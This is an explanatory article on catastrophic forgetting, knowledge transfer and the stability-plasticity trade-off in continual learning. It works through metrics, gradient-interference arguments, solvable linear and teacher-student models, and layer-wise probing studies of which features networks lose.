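# Catastrophic forgetting and knowledge transfer in continual learning: what a shared library of features can and cannot do

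## What are catastrophic forgetting, knowledge transfer and the stability-plasticity trade-off?

Continual learning means training one learner on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. When neural networks are trained this way, learning later tasks tends to cause a large loss of performance on earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a small network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs (task A) and classifies 95% of new photographs correctly. It then learns to tell cars from lorries (task B), with no more cats or dogs in the training data. It soon does well on task B, but its accuracy on task A falls to about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

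Having learned task A can also help the network learn a new task. A network that already detects edges and outlines may need fewer pictures of lorries than one that starts from nothing. Such effects are called knowledge transfer. Forward transfer is the gain on a new task from having learned earlier ones. Backward transfer is the change in performance on an earlier task caused by learning later ones, and when it is negative, it is forgetting. Earlier learning can also make the network do worse on a new task than a fresh learner would, which is called negative transfer.

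Learning one task can help or harm performance on another through the same parts of the network, so it is hard to get transfer without forgetting. One proposed solution is a shared library of learned features, which every task uses through a few numbers of its own.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought catastrophic forgetting to wide attention in 1989 with a network that did sums. They trained it by backpropagation, the standard method, which calculates how much each connection strength (or weight) contributed to an error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, reports the experiment and its results. The network first trained on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right.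 It then trained only on the 17 "twos" sums (2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2). Within one to five trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the score was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the ones right.

Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but they had mostly assumed the disturbance was mild or easy to avoid. McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment compared the network's forgetting with people's. In a 1959 study, Barnes and Underwood had taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. People's memory of the first list faded gradually. At a stage where they still recalled about half of it, the network recalled almost none. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of units, the size of the weight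 changes and the amount of practice on the first list, and they tried freezing some of the weights, but none of this helped enough. The network learned both lists easily when it was trained on them together, so it had enough capacity for both, and the damage came from the order of training.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same in a different test, in which a model studies items one after another and must later tell them from new ones. The networks rapidly lost items they had learned well. More learning also did not steadily improve their ability to tell old items from new ones, and in some cases reduced it. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one that started with prelearned memories, but none solved the two problems.

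These scores don't fully measure how much of the old learning is lost. The early studies used a strict test, in which every output unit had to be within 0.5 of its target. As French recounts, Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that it often did so very quickly. Later work found cases where it did not. Similarly, a rat that learns to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again learns the second 40-second interval no faster than it first learned the 8-second one, as if the original learning had left no trace. Rats that first learn both intervals together, however, can later switch between them rapidly.

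All of these networks were tiny by present standards. The recent essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining (a long first round of training on broad data) have since substantially reduced forgetting in large language models, but not eliminated it. It argues that transfer is now the weaker point, because a model trained on a huge number of tasks still does not learn an entirely new domain as efficiently as one might expect.

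### Stability and plasticity

The phrase "stability-plasticity dilemma" is older than the sums experiment and originally referred to a question about brains. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, dates it to his own work of 1980. The fullest early statement is in Grossberg (1984), *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*. He asked how a system can be stable enough to resist changes in its surroundings that don't affect its success, yet plastic enough to adapt quickly to changes that do. In one of his examples, an adult's sense of where to reach for a visible object hardly changes from year to year, but it adapts rapidly when the adult puts on prisms that invert the view. If the memory behind the skill can change that fast, something must keep it from changing in response to every passing signal.

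Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, treated the stability-plasticity trade-off as a design problem for a network that learns to sort inputs into categories. One part of their network stores familiar categories and refines them. They argued that this part alone would be either rigid, unable to form new categories, or unstable, constantly recoding the ones it had. A second part detects mismatches. When an input differs too much from the stored pattern it has activated, this part shuts that category off, and the network searches for a better one or creates a new one. This protects old categories from being recoded by unfamiliar inputs. A single setting, "vigilance", determines how close a match must be.

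Researchers in continual learning now use the phrase more narrowly, for the conflict between keeping old knowledge and remaining able to learn new things. Making smaller weight changes during task B helps the network keep more of task A, but it also learns less of task B. If the weights don't change at all, the network forgets nothing but can't learn task B. Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new tasks, even when nothing is done to protect the old ones, which is called loss of plasticity. "Trade-off" is a better word than "dilemma" here because a method can improve on both sides at once. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both lists when trained on them jointly, so weights that worked for both existed.

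Forgetting is sometimes useful. Grossberg points out that motor skills suited to an infant's body would be useless to an adult, so the brain benefits from overwriting them. Mendez and Eaton (2022), in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, give the example of a household robot that moves from a small flat to a two-floor house. What it learned in the flat may help it adapt to the house, but a complete memory of the old floor plan can become a burden. Nearly all studies nevertheless treat every earlier task as still important, and so do the measures below.

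### Features, readouts and the idea of a library

The inner layers of a neural network turn the input into intermediate quantities called features. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one feature might respond to a vertical stroke and another to a closed loop. The readout, the final mapping from features to answers, then combines them. For example, two loops, one above the other, count in favour of "8". Training sets the weights in both the inner layers and the readout.

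A network trained on several tasks can share some weights between tasks and reserve others for a single task. Commonly, all tasks share the inner layers and each task has its own small readout. Training on task B then leaves task A's readout unchanged but alters the inner layers, so task A's readout receives different features from the ones it was fitted to. Interference is the harm that an update for one task does to another in this way.

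A shared library is like a restaurant kitchen's shelf of stocks and sauces, where each recipe lists how much to take of each. A new dish is quick to develop if the shelf already holds what it needs (forward transfer). If someone improves the chicken stock, every dish that uses it may get better (positive backward transfer). But if a cook salts the stock to suit a new soup, other dishes that use it come out wrong even though their recipes haven't changed (interference). Transfer and interference both happen because the dishes share ingredients.

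In a network, the shelf is a set of features, modules or parameter directions, and the amounts are a task's coefficients. In the simplest case the library holds k features, φ1 to φk, and a task's answer to an input x is a weighted sum:

answer = c1·φ1(x) + c2·φ2(x) + … + ck·φk(x)

Each task has its own c1 to ck, and all tasks use the same φ's. When tasks combine the elements linearly like this, the library is also called a shared basis.

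Mendez and Eaton argue for a more elaborate kind of reusable part, where one module's output becomes the next module's input. A robot that can fetch objects and find its way around a building should need little extra training to deliver a stapler to someone's office. The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of parts. Ten parts that a task can either use or leave out allow 1,024 combinations, so a modest library might serve many tasks. A part that a new task does not use need not change, which protects the older tasks that rely on it.

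French argued early on that forgetting was largely caused by overlap. When two inputs activate the same inner units, they also use the same weights, so learning one can disrupt what the network learned about the other. His remedy, activation sharpening, boosted the most active units for each input and damped the rest, so that different inputs shared fewer units. This markedly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But sharing fewer units also made the networks generalise worse to new examples.

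### Three settings, and why one is hardest

A result about forgetting is hard to interpret without knowing what information the network had at test time. The usual scheme for describing this, from *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), is based on task identity, meaning which task an input belongs to. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) uses the standard illustration, split MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).

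In **task-incremental learning**, the network receives the task identity along with each input at test time. Given a digit from the first task, it only has to classify it as 0 or 1. The network can have a separate readout for each task and use the one that matches the task identity.

In **domain-incremental learning**, the network is not told which task it is facing, but the possible answers stay the same and only the inputs change. In a split MNIST version, the network could classify every digit as even or odd. Mendez and Eaton's example is a classifier of cats and dogs that meets new lighting conditions or new cameras. The network only has to identify the animal and does not have to work out which camera took the picture. The sums experiment is closest to this setting, since the answers were numbers in both phases and no label showed whether a sum belonged to the ones or the twos.

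In **class-incremental learning**, each task adds new answers, and the network has to choose among all of them without being told which task an input comes from. On split MNIST, it must pick one of ten digits.

The class-incremental setting is the hardest because the network has to infer the task as well as solve it. Suppose a network separates the two digits within every pair perfectly but can't tell which pair an image comes from. It scores 100% when given the task identity, but only 20% when it has to guess among the five pairs. Sequential training also gives it little chance to learn to distinguish digits from different pairs, because zeros and eights, for example, never appear in the same round of training. While the network trains on eights and nines, every example pushes it towards answering "8" or "9", and none pushes it back towards "0".

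Even this setting is easier than many real situations. *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* points out that all three scenarios, in their usual form, still mark where one task ends and the next begins during training, and that most methods need this signal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) lists further settings, including one with blurred boundaries, where neighbouring tasks share some classes.

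### Measuring forgetting and transfer

The usual measures all come from one table. To fill it in, researchers train a network on tasks 1 to T in order and, after each task, test it on all T tasks. R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The measures also use S(j), the accuracy of a fresh network trained on task j alone. Here is an invented example with three tasks, each a choice between two answers, so guessing gives 50%.

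| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| After training on task 2 | 92 | 84 | 60 |
| After training on task 3 | 74 | 78 | 88 |
| Fresh network, S(j) | 90 | 80 | 85 |

**Average accuracy** is the mean of R(T,j) over all tasks j, which is the mean of the last row of R. Here it is (74 + 78 + 88) / 3 = 80%.

**Forgetting** is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. The drop for each task is the network's best accuracy on it between first learning it and starting the last task, minus its final accuracy. Accuracy on task 1 fell from a peak of 92 to 74, a loss of 18 points, and accuracy on task 2 fell from 84 to 78, a loss of 6, so the mean is 12 points.

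**Backward transfer** is the mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over the earlier tasks, so it measures change from the accuracy right after the network learned each task. Task 1 gives 74 − 90 = −16 and task 2 gives 78 − 84 = −6, for a mean of −11. This mean differs slightly from the forgetting score because learning task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 90 to 92, a small positive backward transfer that learning task 3 then reversed.

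**Forward transfer** is the mean of R(j,j) − S(j) from task 2 onwards. Task 2 gives 84 − 80 = 4 and task 3 gives 88 − 85 = 3, for a mean of 3.5 points. A negative value would mean negative transfer. Some papers instead use the name for the accuracy on a task before any training on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network. In the example, that is 55 − 50 = 5 for task 2 and 60 − 50 = 10 for task 3, for a mean of 7.5 points. The two versions can even have opposite signs, so it matters which one a paper reports.

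These numbers are hard to judge without baselines. The two main baselines are separate models, where each task has its own model, and joint training, where one model trains on the data of all tasks at once, which continual learning normally rules out. The comparison below adds a deliberately useless learner, a network that stops changing after task 1, and assumes that joint training would reach 91, 85 and 88%.

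| Learner | Final accuracy on tasks 1, 2, 3 | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained in sequence | 74, 78, 88 | 80 | 12 | −11 | +3.5 |
| Network frozen after task 1 | 90, 55, 50 | 65 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Separate models | 90, 80, 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint training | 91, 85, 88 | 88 | – | – | – |

The frozen network and the separate models both have a perfect forgetting score, the first because it learns nothing new and the second because they share nothing. Low forgetting alone is therefore weak evidence that a method is good, at least when the task identity is available. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) make this point about the task-incremental setting in *Three types of incremental learning*. Since using a separate network for each task removes forgetting, they argue that the real challenge is to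 share what the network has learned across tasks, balance performance against the computation required, and achieve positive transfer. When the task identity is not available, separate models are no longer such an easy solution, because the system must first select which model to use.

The sequential network in the example learned tasks 2 and 3 better than fresh networks would have, but it still ended 5 points below separate models on average, because interference lowered its scores more than transfer raised them. Joint training ended 3 points above separate models, which gives a rough estimate of how much sharing could help on these tasks. This is not a strict ceiling, because joint training can itself suffer when tasks conflict. A continual learner with a shared library should average above 85 here, or match 85 with far less memory than three whole models. Memory belongs in the comparison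 because limited storage growth is, according to Mendez and Eaton, one of the main goals of a continual learner, along with doing well on new and old tasks.

Most remedies for forgetting fall into three families. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the training on a new task, which brings it closer to joint training but requires keeping or generating the old data. The second family estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones, which somewhat reduces plasticity. The third gives each task its own parameters, ranging from a separate readout to an entire network. Giving each task an entire network prevents forgetting but also rules out any transfer between tasks.

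## Why do shared features cause both transfer and forgetting?

A single step of training is enough to show why transfer and forgetting both come from shared parameters.

### One step of training

A task's gradient is a list with one number per parameter: the rate at which the task's loss (its measure of error) rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Call the gradients of tasks A and B gA and gB, and the step size η. A step on task B changes the parameters by −η·gB, and to first order it changes task A's loss by

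change in A's loss ≈ −η × (gA · gB)

The inner product gA · gB is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The step on B also lowers A's loss if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define transfer between two training examples as a positive inner product and interference as a negative one. The inner product is the same in either order, so an equal step on A would change B's loss by the same amount.

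Suppose a network has three parameters. Only task A uses the first, both tasks use the second, and only task B uses the third. Let the gradients of the two tasks' losses be gA = (3, 2, 0) and gB = (0, −1, 4). Multiplying the matching entries gives 0, −2 and 0, so with a step size of 0.1, a gradient step on B raises A's loss by about 0.2. If the middle entry of gB were +1 instead, A's loss would fall by about 0.2. The largest entries, 3 and 4, have no effect on this result because each is multiplied by zero.

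A parameter that only one task uses therefore cannot cause transfer or interference between tasks. Riemer and colleagues conclude that sharing fewer weights is a poor general remedy for forgetting, because it also reduces transfer to future tasks. Their method combines replay with a training rule that moves the parameters toward values where the gradients of different examples point in similar directions.

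In a library of features, the inner product has a simple form. Suppose both tasks use the same coefficients, and take one example from each task, with squared error as the loss. For the coefficients,

gA · gB = (error on A × error on B) × (features of A's example · features of B's example)

where an error is the target minus the network's answer. The more the two examples' features overlap, the more strongly a step on one affects the other. Whether the effect is good depends on the errors. If both answers are too low, the same correction improves both. If one is too low and the other too high, correcting one makes the other worse.

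Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive a similar product for language models. In these models, the features of two contexts usually overlap, so whether a step helps or harms depends largely on the errors. Ren and colleagues distinguish "collision", where a few updates conflict strongly with what the model has learned, from "erosion", where many weak conflicts add up. In one experiment, models trained on maths word problems gradually shifted from answering multiple-choice questions with a letter towards writing out a solution. Skipping the most extreme updates reduced collision but had little effect on erosion.

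The inner product describes only one small step. If training on A has fully converged, gA is close to zero, and the first step on B does almost no harm to A. The harm builds up as later steps move the parameters away from A's optimum. How much the network retains of task A depends on where training on B ends, and calculating this requires a model simple enough to solve.

### A model with two kinds of similarity

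Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, solved a model in which two tasks can resemble each other in their inputs, in their answers, or in both. Every example starts from a short list of random numbers, s, called latent variables. A task turns them into an input and a target:

input x = P·s, target y = Q·s

P and Q are matrices (tables of numbers) that are not given to the network. The network is a single matrix, W, which has to turn x into y. Task 1 has P1 and Q1, and task 2 has P2 and Q2.

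The feature correlation a is the correlation between the entries of P1 and P2, and the readout correlation b is the correlation between those of Q1 and Q2. Hiratani creates P2 by copying each entry of P1 with probability a and drawing a new random number otherwise, and creates Q2 from Q1 in the same way with probability b. If a = 1 and b = 0, the learner has to give new answers to familiar inputs, as on a keyboard where every key now types a different letter. If a = 0 and b = 1, the inputs are new but the answers are familiar, as when someone learns a new script for a language they already speak.

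Training on a task until the error stops falling changes the weights to

new W = old W × (I − U·Uᵀ) + Q·P⁺

Here U contains the directions in which the new task's inputs vary, and multiplying by I − U·Uᵀ removes whatever the old W did along those directions. P⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P, which recovers s from x, and Q then maps s to the right answer. Training therefore erases the network's old responses along every direction that the new inputs use, whether or not the old task still needs them, and writes the new answers there. It leaves all other directions unchanged.

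Both of Hiratani's results follow from asking what the network answers. After task 1 only, a task 2 input produces about a times task 1's answer, because a is the degree to which the input looks familiar. The correct answer is task 2's, which has correlation b with task 1's. The squared error is then 1 − 2ab + a², on a scale where an untrained network, which always outputs zero, has an error of 1. Transfer is the improvement on the untrained network:

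transfer = 2ab − a² = a(2b − a)

This is forward transfer in the second sense described in the previous section, because it measures performance on task 2 before any training on that task.

After task 2, a task 1 input produces (1 − a²) times the old answer, which is what survives the erasing, plus a times task 2's answer. Retention compares the resulting error on task 1 with the untrained network's error:

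retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

A retention of 1 means the network has forgotten nothing. At 0, it does no better on task 1 than an untrained network, and below 0 it does worse.

| Feature correlation a | Readout correlation b | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The worst case occurs when the tasks share features but need unrelated answers. With a = 1 and b = 0, the network responds to task 2's inputs at full strength with task 1's answers. An output of zero would have an error of 1, but an unrelated answer of full size has an error of 2, so transfer is −1. Training on task 2 then replaces all of task 1's answers with unrelated ones, so retention is also −1. Unfamiliar inputs are much safer. They produce almost no response, so the network gains nothing from task 1 but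 overwrites little of it.

Two tasks can be similar in both respects and still harm each other, as the row for 0.9 and 0.3 shows. For a given b, transfer is highest when a equals b and turns negative once a is more than twice b. When a exceeds b, making the inputs more similar reduces transfer, because the network's response to them grows faster than the useful part of that response.

In the last row, some forgetting still occurs even though both tasks need the same answers. After task 2, a task 1 input produces 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 times the right answer. When b = 1, this overshoot is largest at a = 0.5, so the lowest possible retention is 0.94. There is no overshoot when the inputs are identical or unrelated.

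### How far the result extends

The formulas rest on strong assumptions. The network is linear, and inputs and targets are both linear functions of the same latent variables, which are far fewer than the inputs. The formulas cover only two tasks, which are random apart from their correlations, and neither correlation is negative. The tasks share all of W, with no separate readout for each, and training uses unlimited data.

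Hiratani tested the predictions on a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, using images of handwritten digits and targets generated from a binary code for each digit. Scrambling some of the pixels lowered the feature correlation, and changing the mapping from code to target lowered the readout correlation. With intact pixels and an unrelated mapping, both transfer and retention fell below zero. With fully scrambled pixels and the old mapping, retention stayed high and transfer was about zero. One prediction held only partly, because the dip in retention at intermediate feature correlation disappeared after long training. Scrambling pixels is a popular way to test continual learning methods, but these results suggest that it does fairly little harm to retention. A method that does well on such a test may therefore still fail when familiar inputs need new answers.

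Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, reach a similar conclusion for deep, very wide networks, without assuming anything about the data. In a simplified version of their theory, the error on task 1 after task 2 is

2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

The first term measures how much the tasks rely on the same features, and the second how similarly they use them. If the two tasks have identical inputs, this formula and Hiratani's both give an error of 2(1 − b). Shan and colleagues tested their formula on tasks built from photographs, where they could separately vary which images two tasks shared, which of those images mattered for the answer, and how many labels were flipped. The formula predicted forgetting accurately, but the overlap between the inputs alone had no effect on forgetting,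 so a measure of task similarity that ignores the answers is a poor guide to it.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes another such theoretical result, in which the damage occurs when an old feature is prominent in the new task's inputs but unrelated to its labels.

### What the model implies about remedies

Random gating switches off a random selection of inputs for each task and leaves a fraction α active. In both of Hiratani's formulas, this replaces a with αa, as if the tasks had less similar inputs. Averaged over all values of a and b between 0 and 1, the formulas give a transfer of 0.17 and a retention of 0.72 without gating. With a tenth of the inputs active, retention rises above 0.99, but transfer drops to 0.05. Milder gating can improve both. With three quarters active, transfer is 0.19 and retention is 0.85, though a good deal of forgetting remains.

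The right amount of gating depends on the tasks. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, keeping a third of the inputs active raises transfer from −0.27 to 0.09 and retention from −0.03 to 0.92. For two identical tasks, the same gating would lose almost half of the transfer. Because a and b are usually unknown in advance, Hiratani also tried briefly testing the network with task 1's gates at the start of task 2. The better it performed, the more of those gates it kept. This raised average transfer and reduced retention only slightly.

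Making activity sparser with a fixed threshold changed neither transfer nor retention in the model. Unlike gating, a fixed threshold makes a selection that doesn't depend on the task. The result seems to count against remedies such as French's activation sharpening, though Hiratani cautions that it may depend on having far more inputs than latent variables.

The other remedy is to leave every input active and penalise changes to the weights. Penalising the plain distance between new and old weights works badly, because a penalty strong enough to protect task 1 also prevents the network from learning task 2. The Fisher information is a better measure of change because it describes how sensitive the network's answers on the old task are to each possible change in the weights. In this model, a penalty based on the full Fisher information applies only to weight changes that alter the answers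 to old inputs.

With few latent variables and many inputs, task 1 occupies only a small share of the available directions, so the network can learn task 2 from the part of its inputs that lies outside task 1's directions. Retention is then almost perfect whatever the readout correlation, while transfer is the same as without the penalty (−0.27 for a = 0.9 and b = 0.3). But retention fails as a approaches 1, because no directions are left over. If the two tasks require different answers to the same input, no single W can give both. A network can solve that problem only by using the task identity, for example to select separate coefficients for each task, as a shared library does.

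The full Fisher information also takes a lot of memory, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Elastic weight consolidation, a widely used method, keeps only the diagonal, which is one number per weight. In Hiratani's linear model, this protects old tasks much less reliably because it restricts changes in every direction instead of in the few that matter. The diagonal version did far better in the digit experiment than the theory predicts, possibly because few hidden units were active at a time.

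### When the features themselves change

Separate coefficients resolve the conflict between the tasks' answers only if the features stay fixed. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied what happens when the features change. Each task has a "teacher", a fixed two-layer network that labels random inputs. A "student" network learns from the first teacher and then the second, using one layer of features for both tasks and a separate readout for each.

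Two tasks can be similar in two ways, as in Hiratani's model. Feature similarity is the overlap between the teachers' first-layer weights, and readout similarity is the overlap between their output weights. Sorting digits into odd and even, and then into small and large, could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but could use the same readout.

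In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student has room for both tasks. It still forgets, and it forgets most when feature similarity is intermediate, a pattern that Ramasesh and colleagues had already seen in image classifiers. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain this by how the student uses its two units. During task 1, one unit specialises and the other stays nearly idle. If task 2 needs the same feature, the student reuses the specialised unit and changes it little. If task 2 needs an unrelated feature, the student mostly uses the idle unit. When the feature is somewhat similar, gradient descent turns the specialised unit partway towards the new task, which ruins the student's performance on task 1, and uses the idle unit to learn the rest.

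Similarity could also hurt learning of the second task. Students learned it faster at first if its features resembled the first task's, but many then got stuck at mediocre performance. Only students whose two tasks were nearly unrelated reached a very low error. The students that got stuck would have had no trouble learning the second task from random weights, so transfer was negative in the long run despite the faster start.

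Lee, Goldt and Saxe then varied both kinds of similarity in wide networks. When they held one kind fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other, which fits the overshoot in Hiratani's model. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal, so familiar features with new answers were no longer the worst case. The initial speed of transfer depended roughly on the sum of the two kinds.

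The difference is most likely due to the separate readouts. In Hiratani's model, task 2's answers have to replace task 1's in the same matrix, whereas here they go into a new readout. Lee, Goldt and Saxe also measure transfer differently, counting the whole drop in error during training on task 2, including the drop a fresh network would also achieve.

Shan and colleagues found that a network with separate readouts can fail to generalise to a new task. They studied networks with one hidden layer and a very strong penalty on changing it. As long as each task has fewer training examples than there are hidden units, the network can leave its features unchanged and fit a new readout. With more examples than that, it has to change the features. If the tasks are dissimilar, it then fits task 2's training examples and remembers task 1 perfectly but fails on new examples of task 2. It starts to generalise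 when the number of examples per hidden unit reaches one divided by the square of the tasks' similarity. At a similarity of 0.5, this takes four examples per hidden unit, and the network then forgets part of task 1.

Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. In an experiment in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), it rose steadily as two tasks shared fewer classes. Hiratani's formula may explain this. If the inputs remain much alike while the answers diverge, a stays near 1 and retention is about 2b − 1, which falls steadily as b falls.

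### Predicting what the network will forget

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use the gradient inner product to predict forgetting before training on the new task begins. Their theory works in function space, meaning that it follows changes in the network's answers and not in its weights. It assumes that the gradient of each answer stays fixed during training. Let K_AB be the table of inner products between the gradients of task A's answers and those of task B's, and K_BB the same table within task B. Then

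change in A's answers = −K_AB × K_BB⁻¹ × (B's errors before training)

where an error is now the answer minus the target. K_BB⁻¹ works out how much correction each example of task B needs, given that correcting one example also affects the others. K_AB, the cross-task coupling, converts those corrections into side effects on task A. If the features are frozen and only a linear readout learns, the formula is exact. In tests on two large pretrained image models, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

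On split MNIST and split CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, also divided into five tasks of two classes), just one to six directions accounted for 50–90% of the squared change in old answers. This concentration depends on the errors that training on the new task has to correct, and isn't explained only by the general tendency of neural network gradients to line up along a few directions. Hidekel and Raviv tested this by replacing task B's errors with random errors of the same total size. On split MNIST, 90% of the squared change lay in 4 of 500 directions with the real errors, compared with 217 with the random errors.

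This suggests protecting only the vulnerable directions. On split MNIST with one readout for all ten digits, a penalty on those directions reduced forgetting from 99.6 to 11.3 points. Elastic weight consolidation left it at 99.5. It put its strongest penalties on the right weights, but a separate penalty on each weight slows change in general and can't preserve a particular combination of answers, much as Hiratani's model predicts. The targeted penalty worked less well on split CIFAR-10, where it reduced forgetting only from 85.8 to 51.6 points.

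The theory also predicted forgetting less accurately on split CIFAR-10. Hidekel and Raviv compared the overall size of K_AB with actual forgetting for every pair of tasks. On split MNIST the rank correlation was 0.88, so the coupling predicted fairly well which old tasks the network would forget most. On split CIFAR-10 it was 0.36 (p = 0.053), which is weak evidence of any relationship.

Hidekel and Raviv attribute this to the assumption of fixed gradients, which fails more badly for the convolutional network they used on the photographs. The vulnerable directions rotate during later training, by an average of 26 degrees on split MNIST and 34 on split CIFAR-10, so a measurement taken beforehand goes out of date. The overall size of K_AB is also a crude predictor, because it leaves out task B's errors and because strongly coupled tasks can help each other as well as interfere.

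*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how feature change affects forgetting and performance. The researchers varied a setting that controls how far a network's features change during training, from hardly at all (near 0) to freely (1). On split CIFAR-10, forgetting stayed low up to a setting of about 0.1 and then rose sharply. Average performance was best at about the same point, because networks whose features barely changed learned each task less well. The best setting was higher for more similar tasks. With tasks of 40 classes each, drawn from a larger image collection, letting the features change more could reduce forgetting. In that case, the features learned on the first task were useful for later ones and hardly changed again.

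## What happens to a network's features as it learns one task after another?

When a network's accuracy on an old task collapses, it may have lost the features that the task needs, or it may still have them but the old readout no longer fits them. If the features are gone, a shared library has to prevent later tasks from overwriting them, but if only the fit is gone, correcting each task's coefficients could be enough.

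*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. If training on a new task only changed the order in which features reach the readout, every readout coefficient would multiply the wrong feature. Accuracy would collapse even though the network had lost no information.

Something similar can happen in language models. Ren and colleagues saw answers drift from letters to written-out solutions. On a test that accepts only letters, this drift would count as forgetting even if the model could still produce the right answer. Researchers call such cases spurious forgetting.

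### The linear probe

A linear probe helps to tell the two cases apart. After the network has learned later tasks, the researcher freezes it, discards the old readout and trains a new linear one on the old task's training data. If the new readout does well on the old task's test images, the features still carry the information the task needs. The drop in probe accuracy from the end of the old task to the end of the later ones measures feature forgetting, the loss of this information from the features.

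A probe can't fix forgetting by itself, because it needs the old task's data, which a continual learner usually no longer has. Its accuracy also reflects any useful feature, whether the network learned it from the old task or from another one. Much of the dispute over feature forgetting is about this second problem.

### Which layers change

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the layers where forgetting occurs. They trained three common types of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on two tasks in sequence. In one experiment, they split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and gave each task its own readout. In the other, which used CIFAR-100, both tasks had the same labels but different kinds of images. "Aquatic mammals", for example, could mean dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. The network had a single readout for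 both tasks and was not told which task an image came from.

To compare a layer before and after the second task, they fed the same images through both versions of the network. This gives two tables of features, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and each column shifted so that its mean is zero. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then scores their similarity:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

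where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of features match up to a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. In both experiments, the lower layers (those nearest the input) barely changed, while the higher layers changed a great deal. In the ResNet on split CIFAR-10, the score was 0.97 for the lowest block of layers and 0.22 for the highest.

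A layer can change without causing forgetting, so Ramasesh and colleagues also intervened on the layers directly. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it, so learning that task hardly required changing them. When they reset layers to their values from before the second task, resetting the highest layers restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the lowest ones helped far less. Giving each task its own copy of the two highest stages also prevented much of the forgetting.

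They then trained a new linear readout on the features of all the inner layers together, again on split CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 20%.

| Accuracy on task 1 (%) | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning task 2 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After learning task 2 | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| After task 2, with a new readout from all layers | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Untrained network, with a new readout from all layers | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

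The new readout recovered almost everything in the ResNet and the VGG. It relied more on the early layers than a readout fitted before the forgetting did, which again indicates that the damage is in the higher layers. Random features did clearly worse (last row), so having a large enough set of features does not by itself explain the recovery.

Two well-known remedies, elastic weight consolidation and replay, worked mostly by keeping the higher layers stable. Ramasesh and colleagues also reduced forgetting with a simpler method, training only the new readout for up to five passes through the data before letting the rest of the network change. The network still learned the second task about as well. A new readout starts from random weights, so without this step its early errors probably change the shared features in unhelpful ways.

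Training on the second task even improved some of the features. One ResNet trained for 90 passes on the first task, 90 on the second and 90 more on the first. It then performed better on the first task than a network trained on that task for all 270 passes.

### Why similar tasks sometimes do more harm

Ramasesh and colleagues also asked which second tasks cause the most forgetting, and at first got contradictory results. When the first task was to tell apart two animals or two vehicles, a second task of the same kind caused less forgetting than one of the other kind. But when the first task was to classify deer, dogs, ships and trucks, learning cats and horses next caused more forgetting of deer and dogs than of ships and trucks.

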